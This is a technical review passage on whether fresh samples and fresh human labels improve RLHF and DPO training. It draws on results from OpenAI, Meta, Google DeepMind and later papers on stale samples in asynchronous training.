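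### OpenAI's online and offline labels

An earlier experiment better isolates the effect of the labels' age. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize text. For each prompt, people chose the best of four outputs.

In the offline version, all the labelled outputs came from the original language model. In the online version, people labelled the current policy's outputs throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. Both versions updated the policy on its own current samples. Neither used an acquisition function, so selection was random in both, but they differed in which model generated the labelled outputs.

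The final judgements covered 1,024 prompts per task, with a majority vote of three people on each:

| Task | Labels in each version | Online preferred to offline |
|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid story continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

New labels made no clear difference on the style tasks, where 5,000 offline labels also did about as well as 20,000. The reward for those tasks seems to have been easy to learn, which left little for fresher labels to improve. On summaries, the online version did much better than the offline one. The paper's introduction gives the Reddit result as 71%, but its results table gives 64%.

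The other comparisons make the margin look less secure. On Reddit, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on only 40% of posts. On news, it beat the one with 15,000 on only 47%. More labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences between training runs can probably move these results by 10 points or more. Ziegler and colleagues did not estimate that variation because repeating runs with human annotators was too expensive. But the results on the two summary tasks agree, which makes a real gain more likely than either result would alone.

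Fresh labels could not fix a flaw in how Ziegler and colleagues measured quality. The online policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Annotators still preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The final judges had the same instructions, so part of the online gain may come from fitting that shortcut better.

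Online collection also made the problem harder to catch. Labels had to come back quickly, and the reward model might already have learned from a poor annotator's answers before the team identified that person. The system was also complicated to build and debug. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise. In this approach, people label a batch, the reward model is trained on it and then frozen while the policy is trained, and people label the new policy's outputs. They noted that batches would suit active learning, with the current policy's outputs as the candidate pool, but didn't test this.

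Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the batch approach in OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They call it "offline", but they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on all the labels so far, which is closer to periodic training. The summaries to be labelled came from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the human-written references.

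Annotators now agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). In the 2019 project, annotators had agreed with the researchers on fewer than half of the four-way choices, while the researchers had agreed with each other on about 60%. This suggests that slower collection allowed better quality control, but the team also trained its annotators more closely. It also used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and changed the training algorithm, so the better summaries don't show that batch collection works better than online collection.

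### Meta's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger loop, in which Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons on helpfulness and safety over 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two model variants, sampled at varying temperatures to increase diversity. They also rated how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

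Meta said it collected new human preferences on outputs from the latest model versions before each round of tuning because, as in the example above, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike any it has seen.

A plot in *Llama 2* shows reward-model accuracy generally rising as the weekly batches of labels accumulate, with no sign of levelling off. Each batch made the training set both larger and newer. Accuracy might also have kept rising if the same number of labels had all been collected on outputs from the first week's policy. Without that comparison, the plot doesn't show how much of the gain came from newer outputs rather than more labels.

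The process produced five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. According to Meta's own reward models, they overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. GPT-4, a more independent judge, gave the latest version a smaller advantage, but its win rate was still above 60%. In a separate human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

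The rise from V1 to V5 can't be credited to freshness alone, because a good deal else changed:

- The number of labels. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven weeks together supplied only 20% of the total.

- The annotators. Meta recruited more of them over time, and they became more practised.

- The prompts. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones that taught new skills. Meta also deliberately collected more conversations with several turns.

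- The training samples. Up to V3, each version learned only from samples that the preceding version had generated. V3 got worse at some things, such as rhyming in poems, so later versions also learned from the best samples of all earlier ones. *Llama 2* reports a considerable improvement from this change but gives no figures.

- The optimizer. Through V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses. It then added PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the policy on newly generated samples throughout training.

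- Instructions over several turns. After V3, Meta added a technique that helps the model keep following an instruction from the start of a conversation.

The loss of rhyming suggests that fresher samples aren't always better. The V3 policy trained on the newest samples available, and bringing back older ones apparently fixed the problem. Those samples were used to update the policy, so we can't tell from this whether old preference labels are useful.

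*Llama 2* describes no acquisition function, so its results are not evidence about automatic query selection. Meta did influence which comparisons it collected by using harder prompts and pairing responses from different models. These choices may have made the labels more informative and so contributed to the rise from V1 to V5.

Better policies also made labelling harder. The share of pairs that annotators called negligibly different rose sharply over the batches. On helpfulness, the final reward model predicted the preferred response in 80.7% of pairs with a significant difference but only 54.7% of pairs with a negligible one. Fresh labels are more relevant to the current policy, but those comparing two nearly equal responses may do little to improve the reward model.

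*RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that online iterative RLHF can improve models significantly. It attributes the benefit of new data partly to strategic exploration of prompts and responses and partly to reduced distribution shift. These are close to the two causes this report tries to separate, chosen queries and fresh samples, but neither project's results measure them separately. *RLHF Workflow* also notes that the data and training details are not fully public, so outsiders can't easily run the control experiments needed to separate them.

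### Old labels in a new reward model

Teams that collect new labels usually keep the old ones. Bai and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and Meta all retrained their reward models on the accumulated data, so the newest labels can be a small minority. Anthropic's online data made up 19% of its helpfulness comparisons, and the last Llama 2 batch made up 18% of Meta's own labels. If Meta's 14 batches had been equal in size, the last would have made up 7%.

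New labels can still matter when they are a minority of the training data, because stale labels probably do damage mainly by leaving gaps that new ones can fill. In the example of the nervous speaker, the early labels don't contradict the new ones, because they concern answers with at most three tips. A flexible enough reward model can learn from both that the first few tips help and later ones hurt. Meta's experience is consistent with this. It kept publicly available comparisons in the reward model's training data, many of them on text from other sources, and saw no harm from them.

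*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each of six rounds, Meta collected new preference labels on pairs of responses from two different models. The reward model trained on all the preference data available, while DPO trained the policy only on the latest batches. One plausible reason is that a reward model benefits from examples of both good and bad answers, whereas DPO directly changes the probability of the responses in its pairs. Training on responses the policy no longer writes would waste part of that update.

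These rounds don't isolate the effect of fresh samples either. Meta also collected new supervised fine-tuning data in each round and deployed models with different strengths, such as coding. Annotators could also edit the response they chose to improve it, which produced rankings of three responses: edited, chosen and rejected. The edited response may be better than anything the current policy would write, so even the latest batches are not purely on-policy.

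The same problem of growing data arises outside chat models. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds of training on a tower-building task in a simulated world. The first reward model used human feedback on 55,000 episodes from an agent trained by imitation. The second used that feedback plus new feedback on the improved agent, so it had both more labels and newer ones. The paper leaves open how performance depends on the amount of data and how best to alternate training with collection.

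A team that already runs such a loop can measure the value of refreshing by splitting a single batch of labels. If it can afford 20,000 more, for example, it can choose one set of prompts at random and buy 10,000 labels on the SFT policy's responses and 10,000 on the latest policy's responses to the same prompts. It then trains one reward model on the old labels plus the first half and another on the old labels plus the second half, and trains a policy against each from the same checkpoint with the same training prompts. If people prefer the policy from the second half, the newer responses made the difference, subject to variation between runs. All 20,000 labels can go into the next reward model, so the main extra costs are one more training run and the final judging. Simulated annotators would make the test even cheaper.

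## What sampling from the current model adds when no new human labels are bought

It is cheaper to sample new responses from the current model and keep the old human labels than to buy new ones. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what this adds in 2024, and later researchers have either built on their experiments or disputed them.

### One set of labels, two ways to use it

The team used four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena votes between chatbot answers. For each, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original human labels. The gold model then relabelled every pair, and the team treated its labels as the truth from then on.

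The team trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the team first trained a smaller proxy preference model on the same pairs. At each of 4,000 steps, the current policy generated two responses to each of 32 prompts, the proxy picked the preferred response in each pair, and the policy trained on the results. The proxy and both policies had 770 million parameters each.

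Both policies minimised the same loss, IPO (identity policy optimisation), which is a close relative of DPO:

$$\Big(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the same difference in log-probabilities as in the DPO loss. DPO always gains a little by widening the gap between winner and loser, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises again beyond it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the team's main setting, the target gap is 5, so the winner's probability should grow by about 150 times the loser's factor. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$. Its appendix implies $1/(2\beta)$, which also fits its statement that a larger $\beta$ regularizes more.)

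Tang and colleagues used the gold model to compare each trained policy with a fixed strong one on 2,048 prompts, then plotted win rate against KL divergence from the SFT policy. Both methods eventually over-optimized, but the online policy generally had a higher win rate at equal divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two.

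Uneven tuning doesn't explain this, because the offline results combine runs with several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online method used one setting throughout.

Query selection does not explain the online arm's advantage. The arm bought no new gold labels, and it drew prompts uniformly, without an acquisition function. The proxy judged whichever two responses were sampled. The whole advantage therefore comes from some aspect of using fresh samples.

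However, the online policy differed in both its responses, which were new, and its labels, which came from the proxy instead of the gold model. The second change probably hurt, since the proxy is an imperfect copy of the gold model. A run on the original responses with the proxy's labels would have settled this, but Tang and colleagues didn't include one.

### The same responses in a different order

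An online run produces a wider range of responses than the original dataset contains, because the policy keeps changing. To test whether this variety is all that matters, the team saved all 4,000 batches of prompts, responses and proxy labels from the online run and trained a new policy on them offline.

If the new policy sees the batches in their original order, it should reproduce the online run, because it starts from the same SFT policy and takes the same updates. Tang and colleagues checked this, and the training statistics agreed to about 0.1% for most of the run.

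They then shuffled the batches. The new policy saw the same responses with the same labels, but a response that the online policy wrote near the end might come first. Most of the online advantage disappeared. Even when they tried several hyperparameter settings, training on the shuffled data was little better than training on the original pairs.

This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because the two runs differ only in when the learner trains on each pair. They share the same prompts, responses, labels, loss function and starting point.

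The nervous speaker example shows why the order matters so much. The SFT policy there never gives more than three tips. Late in the online run, the policy compares an answer with four tips and one with six, and the proxy prefers four. A learner given this pair at the start would almost never write either answer. IPO requires only a gap of 5 between the two values of $g_\theta$. The learner can achieve this by making the four-tip answer $e^5$ times less probable than it was and the six-tip answer $e^{10}$ times less probable. The loss on this pair is then zero, but the policy writes no better than before.

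Something like this does seem to happen. In all of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preferred responses in the original dataset became less probable during training, and their probability fell most steeply under offline policies. Those policies were learning to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, as the loss requires, without making the preferred ones more probable. An online policy can also make both responses less probable, but it has just written them, so the change affects what it writes next, and the next batch shows where the probability went.

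The samples don't have to be in exact order. As the team increased the amount of shuffling, performance held steady at first and then fell significantly. The learner can therefore use samples from a slightly earlier or later policy, which is useful because large training systems rarely keep generation and updates perfectly synchronized.

### Strong responses, weak results

Shuffling also moves the poor early responses toward the end of training, where they might undo some of the progress. If that were the trouble, a dataset with no poor responses should do much better. Tang and colleagues built three such tests from checkpoints of the online run, and had the gold model label all the new pairs:

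| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Final policy (step 4,000) for both | Slightly better than the SFT policy, with a low win rate throughout |
| Policy at step 800 and final policy | No real improvement on two responses from the final policy |
| SFT policy and policy at step 800 | Better than step 800 against final, but not clearly better than the original pairs |

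The policy that generated the first dataset had a very high win rate. A learner trained on its responses for up to 20,000 steps never came close to that win rate, even though the response pairs had gold labels, which the online run did not have.

Using the second dataset made no real difference, even though its paired responses should differ more in quality and so give the learner a clearer signal. So when an acquisition function favours pairs with a large contrast, the contrast doesn't help by itself if the learner would write neither response.

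It did help to have at least one response in each pair from the SFT policy, which is where the learner starts. The original pairs share this property because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned their SFT policy on both responses of every pair. Their explanation is that such data allow one solid step of improvement, much like the first stage of an online run, but are no longer fresh after that step.

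The failure of the strong dataset also contradicts the usual theory. If a policy $\mu$ wrote the data, the exact solution of offline IPO is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta}$$

where $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. Tang and colleagues read this as a promise of improvement on the policy that wrote the data. The derivation assumes that $\mu$ could produce any response at all, and they suspect that this is where it breaks down, because a well-trained policy in practice writes only a narrow range of answers.

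Labels on strong outputs may still be useful. Anthropic used its mixture of labels on better replies to train a reward model, which then scored the policy's own samples, whereas here the policy trained directly on the strong responses. The result is more of a concern for loops that reset the policy each round and retrain it with DPO. Muldrew and colleagues' loop does reset the policy, but it also keeps the early batches, which the SFT policy generated, and that should reduce the problem.

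### Where the order stops mattering

Three results in the same paper go the other way, and they limit how far one can generalise from the shuffling experiment.

The team repeated the comparison with a best-of-2 loss, which ignores the loser and makes the winner more probable, as in supervised fine-tuning. An online advantage remained on two of the three datasets, but this time the shuffled data matched the online run quite well, at least over the range of KL divergence that the method reached. This fits the explanation above. Making both responses less probable can't lower the best-of-2 loss, so even a badly timed pair moves the model toward a good answer.

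Chat Arena is an exception under both losses. With IPO, the shuffled data brought offline training close to the online result. With best-of-2, the original pairs alone did about as well as online sampling, and slightly better at high divergence. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the preferred answers may be enough on this dataset. Those answers may be better than anything the SFT policy writes, but the researchers didn't test that.

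The team also tested the effect of policy size by training policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy and comparing the best results of each method. On two of three datasets, the gap between shuffled data and online training narrowed considerably as the policies grew, while on Chat Arena the pattern was unclear. The gap between the original pairs and online training also narrowed, but more slowly. The larger policies used smaller batches and fewer steps to save computation, and shuffling the data from these shorter online runs might do less damage regardless of policy size. Still, 11 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the trend suggests that order matters less in the models that people now train.

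Freshness therefore has two parts: which responses ever appear in training, and when the learner sees them. Shuffled data supply the responses without the timing, which allows a simple split:

$$\underbrace{\text{online} - \text{offline}}_{\text{whole gain}} \;=\; \underbrace{(\text{shuffled} - \text{offline})}_{\text{which responses appear}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\text{online} - \text{shuffled})}_{\text{when the learner sees them}}$$

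Unlike the split between freshness and selection, the split between the responses themselves and their timing doesn't depend on which is counted first, because the responses have to exist before they can be timed well. For the small policies trained with IPO, timing accounted for most of the gain on every dataset except Chat Arena. With best-of-2, the responses themselves accounted for nearly all of the gain.

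How the gain divides between timing and the responses themselves affects what a team needs to spend. The policy has to generate while it trains if most of the gain comes from timing, but if most comes from the responses, a team can save them from one run and reuse them in almost any order. Measuring the split takes one extra training run on saved data, with no new labels or sampling.

### A strong annotator in the loop

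Tang and colleagues used only models as judges, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also had people judge the finished policies. Their paper, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, compares online and offline versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration, which stops widening the likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough). The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 used in the experiments. In the online versions, it wrote two responses at each step and PaLM 2-L, the largest size, chose between them. In the offline versions, it trained on existing human labels.

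Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the average decided the winner:

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Mean score, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
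| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

The samples may have been small, since the percentages on summaries fit as few as 91 comparisons for DPO and 54 for IPO. Even at those sizes, the online policies would have had 58 wins and 7 losses with DPO, and 35 wins and 2 losses with IPO, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The online policies also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, but on summaries online DPO kept its lead over offline DPO when Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length.

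Gemini Pro served as an automatic judge of summaries during DPO training. The offline policy's win rate against the SFT policy dropped sharply around step 3,500, and the online policy overtook the offline one after 4,000 steps. By then, at 128 pairs per step, PaLM 2-L had made about 512,000 comparisons. Few teams could afford to pay people for that many, but using a model as the annotator makes them affordable.

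These win rates can't be credited to fresh samples alone, because the annotator changed too. Guo and colleagues also tested smaller annotators on summaries, again with Gemini Pro as judge. Online DPO won 82.1% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the version with the smallest annotator 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. Fresh samples labeled by the two smaller annotators were thus no better than old samples with human labels.

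The test has the opposite bias, since it compares a weak annotator with people. The result was different on helpfulness, where online DPO with PaLM 2-S as the policy won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO even when the labels came from the smaller PaLM 2-XS. Labels from PaLM 2-L raised that to 89.3%. So fresh samples can make up for a weaker annotator on some tasks, but PaLM 2-L probably accounts for much of the large margins in the table. The missing control is an offline run in which PaLM 2-L labels the SFT policy's responses once, before training starts.

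### The argument that new samples add nothing

The DeepMind result is puzzling because all of the proxy's information about human preferences comes from the old labels, which the offline policy also had. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to make the most direct challenge to the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. It cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can therefore lose information from the labels but not add any, and sampling from the policy cannot recover what was lost.

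They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes produce the same policy. DPO expresses a reward through the policy's probabilities, so a DPO policy is a kind of reward model. If separate reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of rewards, fitting one to the labels is the same problem as fitting the other. Optimizing a policy perfectly against the fitted reward model then produces the policy that DPO would have found, whatever the size or coverage of the dataset.

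Swamy and colleagues then found the gap in practice when they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same settings for online and offline DPO. The online version sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the offline pairs, and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether they used all the labels or a small fraction of them. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. To control for the extra training, the researchers compared this with a second pass over the offline data.

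The two methods can perform differently even though the theorem shows that they have the same set of best solutions, because finite training runs may reach different ones. When labels cover only some responses, many policies fit them equally well. One may write excellent answers, while another only makes the losing responses less probable than the winning ones.

The researchers test several explanations and reject most of them as complete explanations. Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely changed the win rate, though more samples should have helped if redundant samples simply made optimization easier. The gap also remained when both versions used the same penalty, so online methods did not win only by staying closer to the reference policy.

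Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good response is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule, such as "practical, kind and not too long", from few labels. The online stage then searches only among policies that do well under some simple rule. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labels only by chance.

There is decent evidence for part of this, that a separate reward model learns more from the same labels than a policy does. When both were trained on the same pairs from the same starting point, reward models predicted held-out labels more accurately than DPO policies did. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern on the training pairs, where their proxy models reached 70% to 90% accuracy while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The policies ranked their own samples no better than chance.

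Swamy and colleagues tested online DPO on two tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO added about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference appear in the summary in the same order. Online DPO added nothing there, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so there was room to improve.

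These are good predictions, but they also follow from other explanations. When the task is to choose only two words, a fixed dataset can cover most of the sensible answers, so fresh samples add little. ROUGE-L depends on a reference text that the reward model isn't given. If the reward model can't predict the score, it will mislabel new samples, and drawing them from the current model won't help.

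Two results suggest that ease of judging is an incomplete explanation. In the first, Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, both runs used labels from the same proxy, so any advantage of a separate judge was available to both. Ease of judging therefore can't explain why the shuffled run did much worse under IPO.

The other result comes from Swamy and colleagues' own paper. They built a new offline dataset of responses written by the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO that sampled from the SFT policy only matched offline DPO, even though it still had its reward model and its choice of 25 responses. When the samples came from the policy that offline DPO had already improved, online DPO gained again. If a separate judge were enough, online DPO should have gained in both cases, but it gained only when the policy that wrote the samples had been trained beyond the one that wrote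 the data.

Training on the best and worst of 25 responses had no advantage over training on ordinary pairs when the SFT policy wrote all the responses. This suggests that this form of selection, which requires no new human labels, did not produce the 10 to 12 points alone.

The two ideas most likely describe different steps. A separate judge uses the old labels to score new text, and fresh samples from the current policy provide text whose scores are useful for training it.

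### Coverage and a moving opponent

Theorists have mostly explained the gap through coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses that a trained policy might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) bounds how far RLHF can fall short of the best policy, up to a constant factor, by

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error and $C$ grows as policies within the allowed KL divergence favour responses that the data lack. For DPO, the corresponding $C$ has to allow for every policy, however far from the reference, and can be much larger. With an error of 0.01, a $C$ of 5 gives 0.5, while a $C$ of 500 gives 50, which on most reward scales is no guarantee at all.

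The difference arises because DPO measures the policy's distance from the reference only on responses in the dataset, so its loss doesn't reflect drift toward text that nobody labelled. An online method uses the policy's own samples to estimate the KL divergence, so its penalty includes that drift. The paper proposes a hybrid that adds only this estimate to DPO, using unlabelled samples from the current policy to calculate the penalty. If coverage were the whole problem, this would fix it without a judge for the new samples, but Swamy and colleagues point out that it doesn't completely close the gap.

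Coverage explains only some of the DeepMind results. It explains why data from the final policy failed, because that policy rarely writes the sort of answer the learner starts from. But the shuffled data include responses from every stage of the online run, so poor coverage can't explain why the small IPO policies trained on them did worse. Coverage is a much better explanation for the best-of-2 loss and for larger policies.

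*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers an explanation of how the advantage builds up. Offline, the error shrinks only with the square root of $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. An online learner can use a first batch of about $C$ labels to move toward better responses, which its next batch then covers better, and so on. The paper argues that plain on-policy DPO benefits in this way without special exploration. Its learner, however, gets real feedback on every batch, as in Guo and colleagues' loop or when a team keeps buying labels. The result doesn't carry over directly to a fixed proxy, because the proxy's judgments of new text only extrapolate from what it learned from the old.

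Another argument is that offline and online IPO have different goals. The offline solution gives more probability to responses that are preferred over those of $\mu$, the policy that generated the dataset. Online IPO compares responses with those of the current policy, which improves during training. Calandriello (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*, shows that online IPO with a trained preference model amounts to finding that model's Nash equilibrium through self-play. At the equilibrium, no other policy would win more than half of its comparisons against the trained one.

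Comparing answers against a stronger policy separates good answers from very good ones more sharply, even with the same preferences and no new human labels. Suppose a decent answer beats the SFT policy's answers 90% of the time and an excellent one beats them 95% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the offline solution favours the excellent answer by a factor of $e^{0.05/0.1}$, or about 1.6. If the opponent is instead a policy whose answers are as good as the excellent one, then under Bradley-Terry the excellent answer wins 50% of the time and the decent one 32%, and the factor rises to about 6.

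This probably explains some of the online advantage in IPO experiments. It doesn't explain why the shuffled data did so badly, because that data also includes the strong opponents, though mixed with weak ones. It also applies less clearly to DPO with a reward model, where the learner fits differences between scores and doesn't use a win rate against an opponent.

Reweighting old data could also correct for their coming from the wrong distribution. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to the same shift between training data and the policy's own text, and to weak regularization once the policy is far from the reference. Its method estimates the on-policy objective from offline pairs alone by giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. The paper reports that this reduces over-optimization.

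Reweighting can't make use of a response that isn't in the dataset, however probable that response has become under the current policy. The weights can also become extreme. If the current policy makes each of 100 tokens just 5% more probable, the whole response counts about 130 times as much as before, and a few such responses then dominate the training. Reweighting should work best while the policy is still close to the data, which is also when fresh samples add the least.

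### How far an old judge can go

Sampling takes computation even without new labels. Tang and colleagues generated 256,000 responses in their online run, and they had to train a proxy and run it on every pair. *Humanline* (2025) summarizes recent work as agreeing that online training can reach better performance but takes more computation and time and is less stable.

The gain also runs out, and the true win rate eventually declined. The proxy remained a better judge than either policy throughout, but it became less accurate on the online policy's responses as training went on, and its errors added up. A larger proxy should raise the peak, but it would use more compute per sample. Improving further would take new human labels.

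One comparison by Guo and colleagues bears on how much an outdated judge hurts the policy. They ran online DPO once with the reward model from their RLAIF baseline (RLHF with an AI annotator), trained in advance and then kept fixed, and once with PaLM 2-L judging every new pair directly. Both policies learned from their own current samples with the same loss. The policy trained with the fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of the comparisons, as judged by Gemini Pro. Some of that gap must arise because the reward model was never trained on the later responses. But PaLM 2-L may well have been the better judge from the first batch, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

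## How old the samples can be, and when another model's outputs serve as well

Samples can come from a slightly older policy. Tang and colleagues could shuffle their saved batches slightly without hurting the results. A team that samples at every step has to wait for the slowest response in each batch before it can update the policy, so using older samples saves money by letting the team generate and train at the same time.

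### Refreshing the generator less often

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a paper from Meta, varied the age of the samples directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with semi-online DPO. In this method, a separate copy of the model generates the samples and receives the trained model's current weights every $s$ updates. Setting $s = 1$ gives online DPO, and $s = \infty$ gives offline DPO, where the starting model writes every sample. For finite $s$, the samples are $(s-1)/2$ updates old on average.

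The first task was mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and each pair consists of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. The second was following instructions, with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. There a fixed reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. The annotator and the pairing rule stayed the same at every $s$, so neither a better judge nor an acquisition function can explain the differences between these rows:

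| Updates between refreshes ($s$) | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

The first two benchmarks measure accuracy on math problems. The other two use a GPT-4 model to compare the policy's answers with a baseline's, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for answer length.

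Offline training achieved roughly half the gain of online training on all four benchmarks. On math, refreshing the generator every 100 updates recovered the rest, so the researchers found no loss at any finite interval they tried.

The results for instructions are a little less consistent. Across two benchmarks and two judges, $s = 10$ came within 2 points of online DPO in every case except the Arena-Hard column above, where it kept only 4.8 of the 12.2 points that online training gained over offline. That could be a fluke of one evaluation. The published margins of error cover the evaluation of a finished model, not the variation between training runs.

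The instability at $s = 100$ may come more from repeated prompts than from old samples. The learner went through all 1,000 WildChat prompts in 32 updates, so it would have seen each prompt about three times before the generator changed. The math task, by contrast, had more than 250,000 problems. The researchers also note that they found $s = 100$ unstable with the settings they used for this task, and other settings might have been stable.

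Repetition may also inflate the online gain on WildChat. Training ran for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes over the prompts. The online learner got new responses on every pass, while the offline learner presumably trained on the same ones again. Testing a frozen generator that writes new responses on each pass would show how much of the 30-point gain on AlpacaEval comes from an improving generator and how much from avoiding repeated responses.

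### How much lag asynchronous training can take

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, ran generation and training side by side. The learner trains on samples from an earlier version of itself while the generator produces the next batch. Of the RLHF algorithms they tested, online DPO was the most robust to old samples, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. On an instruction-following task, asynchronous training of Llama 3.1 8B was 40% faster than a synchronous run and reached the same final performance. Further attempts to save computation reduced performance somewhat.

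Most later work on stale samples uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead of DPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. To correct for old samples, it weights each token by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that generated it, and it clips ratios far from 1.

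Losses with GRPO set in at quite different lags:

- In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), the learner accepts only samples up to $k$ updates old. Early training was slower when $k$ was larger, so some cost appears well before anything breaks.

- *GAC* (2026) reports substantial losses on seven reasoning benchmarks with samples 16 updates old, and complete collapse at 32. Its own correction, which controls how the gradients align, nearly removed the loss at 16. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 53.7%, against 53.8% for synchronous training.

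- In *Humanline*, sampling every 64 updates instead of every update made a GRPO policy significantly worse at math, though it saw the same amount of data.

- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, kept training stable with samples 128 updates old, but they had changed the algorithm to do it.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the probability ratios, which become extreme as the samples age, just as they can when a team reweights offline data. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ for weights $w$, measures how far a few responses dominate the update. If 99 responses in a batch of 100 have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 3.9, so the batch carries about as much information as four equally weighted responses. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size drops. *Stale but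 Stable* (2026) addresses the same problem by clipping more tightly where samples are most stale, because a fixed clipping range became brittle as staleness grew.

A limit of 16 or 100 updates from one of these papers doesn't carry over to another team's run, mainly because an update is not a fixed distance. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, make this precise. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and no update direction is larger than $U$, then after $k$ updates the learner's parameters $\theta$ have moved at most

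$$\|\theta_{t} - \theta_{t-k}\| \le k\,\eta\,U$$

from those of the policy that wrote the samples. Ten updates at one learning rate can therefore take the policy as far as 100 updates at a tenth of that rate. In their sweeps with Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of updates between refreshes. A team that doubles the interval should expect to halve its learning rate.

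But lowering the learning rate may only delay collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before collapse. A short run with steadily rising reward is therefore poor evidence that its lag is safe.

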